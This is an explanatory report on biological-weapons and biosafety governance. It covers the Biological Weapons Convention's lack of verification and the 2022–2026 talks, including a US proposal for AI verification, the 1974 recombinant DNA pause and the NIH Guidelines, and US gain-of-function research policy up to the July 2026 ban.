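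Thirteen years passed between the deaths and the admission. The treaty's procedures did little to expose the Soviet programme, and most of what outsiders learned about it came from people who had worked in it. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation there. The only formal complaint so far came from Russia in 2022, about American support for laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted it down.

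Russia agreed in 1992 to let British and American teams visit its sites, but it never opened its military laboratories and the arrangement lapsed within a few years. The US State Department (2025) report on arms-control compliance lists China, North Korea, Iran and Russia in its section on the treaty. The department believes North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, according to RFA's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). It has accused Russia of the same for several years, and both governments deny the accusations.

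### Why there are no inspectors

In 1972 the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors. Western governments signed the treaty anyway, partly because they had already decided they could do without the weapons. The Soviet admission and the discovery of a secret programme in Iraq changed many governments' minds about inspections, and from 1995 the members negotiated a protocol, or supplementary agreement, on verification. Under the draft, governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, and an international body would have visited some of them and investigated suspicious sites.

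The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, after more than six years of talks. American officials argued that the inspections would not detect cheating and would expose US biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. The 1991 visits give the first argument some support, because trained observers walked through Soviet weapons laboratories and left without proof. Fluegel reports that some specialists now think true verification may be impossible.

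Inspections can be useful even when they fall short of proof, because they force a cheat to spend money on disguises and to trust more people with the secret. They can also reassure inspectors. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no programme.

Without the protocol, the treaty has an Implementation Support Unit of about four staff in Geneva, which the members created in 2006. It organises meetings and collects the yearly reports that members are supposed to send about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, though many don't send them. Fluegel describes the treaty as "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

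### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, also defines the weapons it bans by their purpose. Its drafters added three lists of chemicals, sorted roughly by how much peaceful use each has. A chemical on none of the lists is still illegal if someone makes it as a weapon. The lists determine which factories governments must declare and which ones inspectors may routinely visit.

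| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Members | 189 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | about 4 | about 500 |
| Reports on relevant sites | expected yearly, often missing | compulsory |
| Routine inspections | none | yes |
| If a member suspects another | complaint to the Security Council | short-notice inspection, which no member has yet demanded |

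Inspectors confirmed the destruction of every chemical stockpile that members declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, the last of which was destroyed in 2023. Nothing comparable has happened with biological weapons. When Yeltsin said that Russia had stopped its programme, other governments had to take much of his claim on trust.

Chemical weapons are easier to inspect than biological ones because an army needs tonnes of them, and a stock that large is hard to hide or replace. A biological weapons programme can destroy its whole stock and regrow it from a small sample, so an empty store is little evidence that a country is complying with the ban.

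The chemical inspectors have missed things too. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and gave up its declared stocks, but investigators from the treaty's organisation later blamed its air force for several further chemical attacks. In 2017 the organisation certified that Russia had destroyed its declared arsenal. Less than six months later, in March 2018, a former Russian spy was poisoned with a nerve agent in England, and Britain held Russia responsible.

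Governments have used chemical weapons repeatedly in recent decades despite the inspections, while nobody has confirmed that a government has used biological weapons in war since 1945. The comparison is rough because a deliberate outbreak, unlike a nerve-agent attack, might pass for a natural event. But it suggests that how much governments want a weapon can matter more than inspections.

### The talks since 2022

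Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when member states set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists the group's seven subjects, which include scientific advice, peaceful cooperation, and compliance and verification. The group works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. It was meant to finish by the end of 2025, if possible, but did not.

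By the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). A deal was not as close as this figure makes it look, because no government has to stand by the paragraphs it provisionally agreed to if the whole report fails. The remaining text also included decades-old disputes, such as whether a country may challenge another's refusal to export biological equipment to it.

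Even full agreement on the draft would not create inspections. Its main proposal on verification is a further working group, which the next review conference would set up in 2027 to consider possible measures. Delegates have argued at length about what that group may discuss. In February 2026 the United States wanted to limit it to Articles I and II, which cover having biological weapons and destroying them. Many other delegations wanted it to cover more of the treaty, and some wanted to include the promise to share technology for peaceful use. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) records that the US delegation questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in August. Some governments think no system can work without legal force, while others would accept a mix of binding and voluntary measures. Iran and Russia have also raised objections to the draft.

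Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The final session opened on 7 December 2026, with five working days to resolve the remaining issues. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

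### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was a surprise because American governments had resisted binding verification for more than two decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant".

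The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by someone with 29 years' experience of the treaty's meetings, describes what happened next. Trump had spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and the White House published no plan. The United States submitted no paper on it to the working group that December, but held a lunchtime event. There, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his final paragraph but did not connect it to AI. The programme, in UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), included the question "What exactly is AI?" An audience member asked how anyone would test such a system or keep people's trust in it, and the speakers avoided answering.

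DiNanno told the Senate in March 2026 that his staff were trying to make the proposed AI system a reality "in the very near term" (DiNanno, 2026, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*). But at the working group's sessions in February and August, the American delegation argued about the scope and legal status of verification and presented no AI system. The proposal seems to have produced no working design so far.

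A better-developed proposal would face the same difficulty as human inspectors. Software could search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of a hidden programme, and might identify sites worth visiting. But it would still need access to those sites, which only governments can grant, and would have to infer the purpose of equipment that has several uses. According to Fluegel, some specialists are enthusiastic about using AI for this and others are sceptical, but none expects it to solve the problem by itself.

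### A norm, or a weapon few governments wanted

One reading of this history is that the treaty established a norm that nearly all governments keep and none openly rejects. Any member can withdraw on three months' notice, but none has. When Yeltsin admitted the Soviet programme, he promised to end it rather than defending it. The treaty also gave Britain and the United States grounds for confronting Gorbachev, since without it the Soviet programme would have broken no promise.

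CBW Events calls it an "underlying success" that biological weapons did not spread as widely as many commentators had feared, and gives the treaty a major part of the credit. But the weapons might have failed to spread for other reasons. The treaty's members include North Korea, and membership is weak evidence of restraint because a government gives up very little by joining when nobody will inspect it.

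On a less flattering reading, governments gave up weapons they thought had little military use, and the one government that wanted them cheated. The order of events favours this view. Britain had abandoned its offensive programme by the end of the 1950s, and President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the treaty opened for signature. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." The treaty's lack of inspectors also fits this view, because a government is more likely to accept an unverified ban if it thinks its rivals would gain little by cheating.

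Lewis argues on military grounds that biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable, hard to deliver and liable to infect the attacker. He exaggerates when he claims that almost nobody has ever used them. Japan's army spread disease in China before and during the Second World War, and someone killed five Americans with anthrax letters in 2001.

Governments have also disagreed about how useful biological weapons are. Soviet leaders thought them worth an enormous workforce, and American field trials in the 1960s had suggested that they could work over large areas. Nixon's advisers argued, among other things, that the United States should renounce them because cheap weapons of mass destruction would mostly help weaker countries. On that argument, the weapons were not worth the money for a nuclear power but might be for other countries, which gave the United States a reason to want a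 treaty. Signatories other than the Soviet Union also cheated. South Africa's apartheid government ran a smaller secret programme in the 1980s, when it was a member. Iraq, which had signed but not ratified, built biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War.

Choosing between the two readings would require knowing how many governments would have built these weapons without the treaty. In 1989 the director of the CIA said that at least ten countries were working on them, while the 2025 American report has entries on four. This apparent progress is uncertain because the counts are unreliable. Western intelligence missed most of the Soviet programme until Pasechnik defected, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because of biological weapons that turned out not to exist.

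The United States and Britain would probably have given up their weapons anyway. The treaty more likely affected governments with only a mild interest in such weapons, because starting a programme now meant breaking a promise and keeping a large secret. It did little to stop governments that badly wanted the weapons. If it deterred even a few of the less determined ones, that is enough to answer the defeatist objection, though it is a much smaller achievement than one might expect from a treaty with 189 members.

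If biological weapons become more useful, a norm against them might survive, but restraint based on their low military value would weaken. In August 2026, after reports that American researchers had used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria, Lewis argued that AI makes sophisticated weapons easier to design but not easier to use. Guterres was more worried, and told the December session that advances in AI and biotechnology were testing the treaty as never before.

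## The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked biologists around the world to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause that followed the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that everyone observed it. People have cited it ever since, including in debates over the 2012 pause on bird flu experiments and over calls to pause AI development.

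### What the scientists feared

To make recombinant DNA, a scientist typically takes a small loop of DNA from a bacterium, cuts it open with an enzyme and inserts a piece of DNA from another organism. A bacterium that takes up the altered loop copies it each time it divides, so a laboratory can make many copies of a single gene, or large amounts of a protein such as insulin.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, made some of the first recombinant molecules, using DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in small laboratory animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried about what would happen if the tumour genes got into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg put off further experiments because he could not be certain he and his staff were safe. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put genes for antibiotic resistance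 into *E. coli*. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy turned to Berg.

The result was a one-page letter to the journal Science. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, warned that *E. coli* can swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so a dangerous gene might spread unpredictably. They asked scientists to put off two types of experiment:

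- giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria

The letter asked only for careful thought before anyone put other animal DNA into bacteria. It also called for an international meeting and an NIH advisory committee to write guidelines. It conceded that the concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would hold up worthwhile research.

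Cohen and Boyer both signed, so the people asking for restraint included those best placed to do the experiments. The pause did not cover commercial plans, and Stanford applied for a patent on their technique that November.

### From Asilomar to the NIH Guidelines

About 150 people, mostly American scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes them as excited by the prospect of new drugs and terrified of creating a disease by accident. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards.

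The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out the main principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Precautions would be strict at first and change as scientists learned more. A few experiments, such as copying genes for toxins, would stay on hold. The participants also favoured using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that a spill or an infected worker would be less likely to spread them.

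NIH's new committee first met the day after the conference, and NIH issued its Guidelines in June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains that experiments with *E. coli*, the usual host, had two containment levels, one for the laboratory (P1 to P4) and one for the bacteria (EK1 to EK3).

The experiments at the bottom of the scale put DNA into *E. coli* from a harmless bacterium that already exchanged genes with it in nature. They needed only P1, an ordinary laboratory with good working habits, and EK1, the use of K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. The reasoning was that such experiments were unlikely to create a combination that had never occurred naturally.

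Experiments that put random fragments of monkey or human DNA into *E. coli* required the strictest containment, because the fragments might include a hidden virus or a gene that would be active in people. Scientists needed either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria. A P4 laboratory had airlocks, airtight cabinets and showers at the exit. EK2 bacteria were so weak that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 bacteria had also passed tests in animals. Nobody had submitted an EK3 strain for approval by January 1977, so scientists could do this work only in the few P4 laboratories.

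The Guidelines banned some experiments however good the containment, such as copying the gene for botulinum toxin or releasing an organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment.

### Who complied

The claim that everyone observed the pause is hard to check, because nobody was inspecting laboratories and a scientist who broke it would have had good reason to keep quiet. But it is plausible, because the pause lasted about seven months and covered two narrow types of experiment that few laboratories could yet do. NIH also paid for most of the research in the United States, and the letter had asked it to write the rules that would follow.

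The main doubt about the pause concerns Soviet conduct. The Soviet Union sent three respected scientists to Asilomar while it was planning secret weapons work with recombinant DNA, according to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). Biopreparat, the civilian front for the Soviet weapons programme, dates from 1974, the year Berg's group published its letter. The National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes genetic engineering as central to the programme. One aim was to make disease bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which is close to what the letter had asked scientists not to do.

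None of this proves that a Soviet laboratory did any of the listed experiments between July 1974 and February 1975. The official records are still secret. Soviet genetics was also far behind because the state had suppressed it for decades, so Soviet scientists may not have had the skill to do the experiments that early.

The evidence of violations is better for the period after 1976, when NIH began requiring the researchers it funded to follow the Guidelines. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the insulin gene, used a bacterial DNA loop that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved loop, and senators later questioned them about it. In 1980, Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with cells containing recombinant DNA,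 without his university's approval. NIH took away some of his grants.

### How the rules loosened

The first major reassuring evidence came in June 1977, when specialists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. NIH also paid for direct tests. In one, scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself.

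NIH lowered the containment levels in December 1978 and exempted the experiments it considered safest. It also let anyone propose a change to the rules and let the public comment before the committee voted. From then on, NIH revised the rules about every three months. In January 1980 it relaxed them for many experiments with K-12, which scientists used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research altogether (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). Most of the field therefore went from strict rules to almost none in about five years.

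In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making the Guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee considered several versions of the proposal, and in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 to keep the Guidelines compulsory for institutions that received NIH funding.

### Companies and cities

NIH could not impose its rules on companies that took no federal money. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, including some that would have extended the rules to industry, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. In 1980 NIH set up a voluntary compliance scheme for companies, and 51 had registered their safety committees by 1983. Companies also asked NIH for permission to grow bacteria in batches of more than ten litres, which they needed to make insulin and growth hormone.

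Johnson reports that most of industry chose to comply. NIH had no power to check, so the claim rests largely on companies' own accounts. They probably cooperated because a scandal could have revived the bills in Congress, and because the rules were becoming easier to follow every few months.

Some companies did face legal limits, from local governments. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a halt to the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a citizens' board studied them. The board included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business, and none of its members had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed. Other towns made the Guidelines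 compulsory too, as did Maryland and New York State. (The National Library of Medicine is therefore wrong to say that no federal, state or local proposal became law.)

### Arguments over the pause

Scientists called the pause, chose what to discuss at Asilomar and decided when to resume. Senator Edward Kennedy complained about this in 1975. Journalists and a few lawyers attended, but people who lived near the laboratories had no say. The organisers set aside the ethics of altering human genes. According to the South Seattle Emerald, they kept biological weapons off the agenda because they feared an alarmist reaction, though the reason they gave was that the 1972 treaty already covered these weapons.

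Berg defended the narrow agenda by arguing that human gene therapy was still far off, while laboratories needed safety rules at once. If the four-day meeting had also tried to settle the ethics of genetic engineering, it might not have reached agreement on anything. The public gained a role later. NIH added two lay members to its committee in 1976, and from 1978 it required at least six of the 25 members to have expertise in areas such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each local safety committee also had to include at least two people from outside the institution.

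This defence is stronger for ethics than for weapons. Accidents with ordinary laboratory bacteria turned out to be a minor danger, while the Soviet government was already trying to misuse the technique deliberately. In June 1982 NIH's committee considered adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, but decided against it because it thought the treaty against biological weapons was broad enough. The Soviet Union was secretly violating that treaty at the time. Still, a debate about weapons at Asilomar would probably not have changed Soviet policy.

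Another criticism is that the pause is not evidence that pauses avert disasters. If the experiments were harmless, stopping them prevented no harm and delayed some useful science. James Watson, who shared a Nobel prize for discovering the structure of DNA, signed the letter but came to regret it.

Its defenders reply that nobody could have known this in 1974. A seven-month delay was a small sacrifice even if the chance of a serious epidemic was only one in a thousand. Scientists also relaxed the rules because of evidence, much of which they gathered while working under those rules. This is a good defence of the decision, but it is not evidence that the pause prevented a disaster.

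Berg also thought that early caution helped the field succeed, and the National Library of Medicine agrees that this caution did much to calm the public. The evidence from Cambridge is mixed. Scientists' own warnings helped alarm the city, but when the citizens' board decided that the work could continue, it had a set of rules to adopt.

The pause shows that scientists in a competitive field can agree to stop, at least briefly, without any legal threat. But Berg's group asked for much less than a permanent ban. Most biologists could keep working on something else, and they knew that a meeting early the next year would discuss how to restart. A request to give up a profitable line of research for ten years would be a much harder test.

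### The draft policy of August 2026

NIH's Guidelines, amended many times, still apply, but NIH is preparing to replace them. They cover experiments based on the technique used, so a laboratory that grows a dangerous natural virus without modifying it can fall outside them. On 19 August 2026, NIH published a draft policy that would cover biomedical laboratory research with any biohazard that may threaten human health. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) defines such biohazards to include natural microbes that cause human disease, genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants, and toxins.

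The draft would relax some rules and tighten others, according to NIH's table of the changes (2026). A single member of a local safety committee could approve certain low-risk experiments on its behalf, which the Guidelines do not allow. Institutions would have to publish accident reports on their websites. They would also have to give NIH a written assurance of compliance every four years, much as they already do for research on people.

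The policy would apply to all covered research at any institution that receives NIH money, even if someone else paid for the project. It would not bind companies that receive none, and NIH asked how to encourage them to comply voluntarily. Biosafety Now, a campaign group, had told the agency that the new rules should apply to everyone and be written into law, according to NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026). NIH cannot do that without Congress, which has not passed such a law in the 50 years since the first Guidelines.

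Comments closed on 19 October 2026. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final policy for that fall, but NIH appears not to have published it by early December. The new rules would take effect six months after publication, so the Guidelines will probably stay in force until at least mid-2027.

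## Limits on research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The biologists who paused their work in 1974 worried about making harmless bacteria dangerous. Since 2011, scientists have been divided over experiments that start with viruses that can already kill people. These experiments are one kind of gain-of-function research. Most such research is uncontroversial, such as engineering bacteria to make insulin. The dispute is over work that could help a pathogen spread, cause worse disease or get past a vaccine.

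### The bird flu experiments and two pauses

Few people catch H5N1 bird flu, but about 60% of those known to have caught it in its early years died. The real death rate is probably lower, because doctors miss mild cases. The virus has never spread easily from person to person. In 2011 two teams with NIH funding, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered it to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

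The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could evolve to spread this way, and which mutations health officials should look for in wild viruses. Other scientists feared that an altered virus would escape from a laboratory, or that someone would use the published details to make one. A federal advisory board first asked the journals to leave out the details, then accepted revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012.

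In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a 60-day halt to this work. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the halt lasted about a year, and new US rules followed within weeks. As in 1974, the researchers who could do the experiments chose to stop, though no law required it. This halt was longer but covered only one line of work on one virus.

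The government began the next pause after several accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, all unrelated to the ferret experiments. In one, a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention laboratory sent live anthrax to other laboratories that were not equipped to handle it. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about affected projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). The White House asked privately funded researchers to join the pause but could not require them to.

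### Three reviews in five years

The funding pause ended in December 2017, when HHS introduced a review framework. If a funding agency such as NIH "reasonably anticipated" that a project would create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, the agency had to refer the proposal to an HHS committee. The committee weighed the project's risks against its benefits before the agency could fund it. No other department set up such a process. By early 2023 the committee had reviewed only three projects.

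The low number could mean that little of this research was going on, as supporters of the existing rules concluded, or that agencies were failing to refer projects. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found the referral test open to "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. NIH also had a conflict of interest, because referring a proposal it wanted to fund meant sending it to a second, slower review. HHS never published how many proposals agencies had referred and then withdrawn, so outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

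Whether the rules covered a study could depend on the meaning of "enhance". At the Wuhan Institute of Virology, researchers with NIH money gave a bat coronavirus the spike proteins, which a virus uses to attach to cells, of other coronaviruses. The altered viruses could infect human cells, but so could the original, so some experts argued that the work had not enhanced anything. NIH reportedly concluded that the study did not meet the criteria of the 2014 pause or the 2017 framework, but critics thought both should have applied.

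The COVID-19 pandemic turned this into a political fight. Nobody has established whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. GAO interviewed eight specialists for *High Risk Research* (2026). One was convinced "beyond a reasonable doubt" that gain-of-function research had caused the pandemic, and another thought a laboratory accident was one of several plausible explanations. The other six could not name any outbreak or illness that had definitely come from such work. Seven of the eight said the research had advanced scientific knowledge, but only four thought it had helped produce vaccines or treatments.

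### From the 2024 policy to the executive order

In May 2024 the White House science office issued a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. It sorted risky research into two categories. The first covered certain experiments with listed agents and others that could be misused. The second covered experiments likely to produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, even if the starting organism could not. Research in the second category needed review by the funding agency and sometimes its parent department. The final policy was narrower than the office's 2023 proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

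Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter control, gave the 2024 policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was much clearer than the old guidance, though he was disappointed that the public would not learn the details of risky projects.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the science office to replace it within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the replacement was ready. In June, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH began ending its support for such projects in countries of concern, such as China, and suspending the rest.

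The 120-day deadline for the new policy passed in early September 2025, and the science office approved the policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. By then, the suspension had lasted more than a year instead of about four months, and researchers whose projects were suspended had no review body to appeal to. The order had also set a 180-day deadline for a strategy on research without federal money, but in July 2026 the government was still saying that a working group would explore the matter.

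### What the July 2026 policy bans

The US Government policy bars federal agencies from paying for dangerous gain-of-function research at home or abroad. It defines this as research with a biological agent that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful
2. disrupting a helpful immune response to it, or the protection a vaccine gives
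3. making it resist useful drugs or other treatments, or making it harder to detect
4. making it more stable or better at spreading
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent, as American scientists have done with the influenza virus of 1918

Research with an outcome on the list is banned only if it could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a crop disease that shuts down trade. Without this second condition, the ban would cover much ordinary microbiology, because the definition of a biological agent includes any microbe that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment.

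A second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes and to serious consequences. An agency may fund a project in this category if a new independent body first reviews it and advises that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy defines an outcome as potential if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". It bans projects with a "substantial risk" of the outcome. The policy puts no number on either phrase, so a project with a 5% risk might fall into either category.

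The policy also bars federal money for any life-sciences research in countries of concern, and for work abroad by institutions or people on a government list. Research in other countries with weak oversight needs a separate assessment.

### One grant application

Suppose a university team wants federal money to study how a common bacterium becomes resistant to a new antibiotic, so that hospitals can recognise resistant infections early. Resistance is on the list of outcomes, but other drugs still work against the bacterium, so a public-health disaster seems unlikely.

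Before applying, the lead researcher must decide whether the project meets either definition and record the answer in a signed attestation. The policy tells researchers to consider several types of risk, including "epistemic" risk, a term it does not explain. A university official must then certify that the application is truthful.

If the researcher says the project might qualify, a university committee with at least five scientific experts helps write a first analysis of the risks and benefits. If the agency is interested in funding the project, the committee and the researcher prepare a full assessment and a plan for keeping the work out of the banned category. The team might agree to use a weakened strain or to stop if resistance passed a certain level.

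The file then goes to the independent review body, whose members are supposed to include specialists in microbiology, medicine, ethics, law enforcement and national security. The body should respond within 90 days where practical, or 30 for urgent work. It only makes a recommendation, and the agency decides. A bill that senators reintroduced in 2025 would have given a separate board the final say over funding.

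The single body corrects one fault of the 2017 framework, under which NIH decided which of its own projects to refer. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, emphasized this change. But the agencies receive every attestation first and are responsible for spotting projects that researchers should have declared, so much of the screening still depends on them.

If the researcher answers no, the application can go through the ordinary funding process. The review body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of these negative attestations each year. At the maximum rate, a researcher who gave false answers in four different years would have a 68% chance of at least one audit. Federal inspectors check the boards that review research on people far less often than that. But the policy sets no minimum rate. NIH alone has typically made around 10,000 new research awards a year, so auditing a quarter of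 the negative answers could mean checking thousands of proposals.

Suppose the team wins the grant and a bacterium in the laboratory unexpectedly becomes resistant to several drugs. If the result may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop the work immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. If the researcher fails to recognise and report such a result, both the researcher and the university can face penalties up to the five-year ban on new funding.

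In 2001 Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive for mice reported that they had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals. A duty to stop and report makes sense for a result like that, but it's harder to defend punishing a researcher for failing to recognise one, especially when the definition is so difficult to apply.

The False Claims Act gives the university a further reason to be careful. Agencies must state in each grant that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay, which is a test under the Act. A university that knowingly gave a false attestation might therefore have to pay the government three times what it lost.

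### The rules in December 2026

This procedure is not yet fully running, because agencies must first tell universities how to follow it. The policy sets two deadlines for that guidance, 180 days in its first section and 120 days in its fourth. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter one, which fell in the second half of November. NIH appears not to have published its guidance by early December. Universities have until January 2027 to set up their committees.

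The government had promised to set up the review body by late October 2026. NIH says the suspension will end once both the guidance and the review body are in place, and that the projects it flagged in 2025 will stay paused until then. The temporary suspension therefore still governs many researchers' work in practice.

### Private money and computer models

The ban is only a condition of federal funding, so private research stays outside it unless Congress passes a law. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, according to a Gryphon Scientific consultancy estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service. Most of that work is probably well outside the banned category, but the policy doesn't require companies that take no federal money to report any of it.

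The policy also leaves a smaller gap inside universities. An institution that receives federal life-sciences money must look for dangerous gain-of-function research on its premises, whoever funds it, and report it to the government once a year. But the policy only "strongly encourages" the institution to stop such research if it is privately funded. A foundation could in principle fund a university experiment that NIH is not allowed to fund, though few universities would want to report it to NIH.

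Some limits do apply to private laboratories. Under a 2002 law, anyone who keeps certain dangerous microbes and toxins, known as select agents, must register with the government and follow security rules. The programme controls who may hold these agents, regardless of who funds the research, and violators face fines. In 2023 it covered 226 organisations and 8,599 people. So Congress can regulate private biology by passing a law, and the gap in the July 2026 policy comes from its legal basis.

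Research done entirely on computers is also mostly outside the ban. A scientist with federal money may build software that designs new biological agents, or use it to design one, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent in a laboratory. This boundary can be defended because a computer file cannot infect anyone, but it is less reassuring if the file could help someone else make the agent where the policy does not apply. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but the policy gives that group no power to stop anything.

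### The dispute over vagueness

HHS presents the US Government policy as a clear improvement, saying on its web page about the policy that it replaces "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with a single standard. In an HHS press release, Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promised "clear, enforceable safeguards". Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

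Many microbiologists found the new U.S. policy on risky pathogen research very unclear. Even Lipsitch, who wants strict rules, said that the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), an extract from a news report in Science. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the government intended to discourage infectious-disease research of all kinds.

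ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, supports oversight of pathogen research but calls the difference between dangerous and potentially dangerous research "ambiguous as written". Under the policy's main table, agencies may fund potential dangerous gain-of-function research after review. But the policy defines the risk mitigation plan that every such project needs as "not a plan on how to allow" such research. An official relying on the table could therefore approve a project that an official relying on the definition would refuse.

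The policy is also unclear about how a project's benefits should count. Its opening describes research so risky that nobody should do it "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition says that officials should weigh a project's help in developing medicines against the possible harm. Officials who read that footnote generously could let many projects through. HHS is right that one document now replaces several, but researchers also need to know which experiments are forbidden, and the policy is less helpful on that.

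Gronvall's most practical complaint is that researchers often run an experiment because they cannot predict its result. A cautious scientist who could lose funding for five years may pick another subject. No committee will see the abandoned idea, so it will be hard to measure how much research the rule prevents. Allen Segal of ASM told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should invest in facilities and training to make the work safe instead of risking a ban on useful research.

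The suspended projects are the best evidence of a broad definition's effects. NIH said 40 projects it paused in 2025 would stay paused, and about half involve tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of the full Science report. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it with antibiotics, so few specialists see it as a likely cause of a sudden pandemic. Other suspended projects studied antibodies the body makes against deadly viruses but did not use the viruses themselves.

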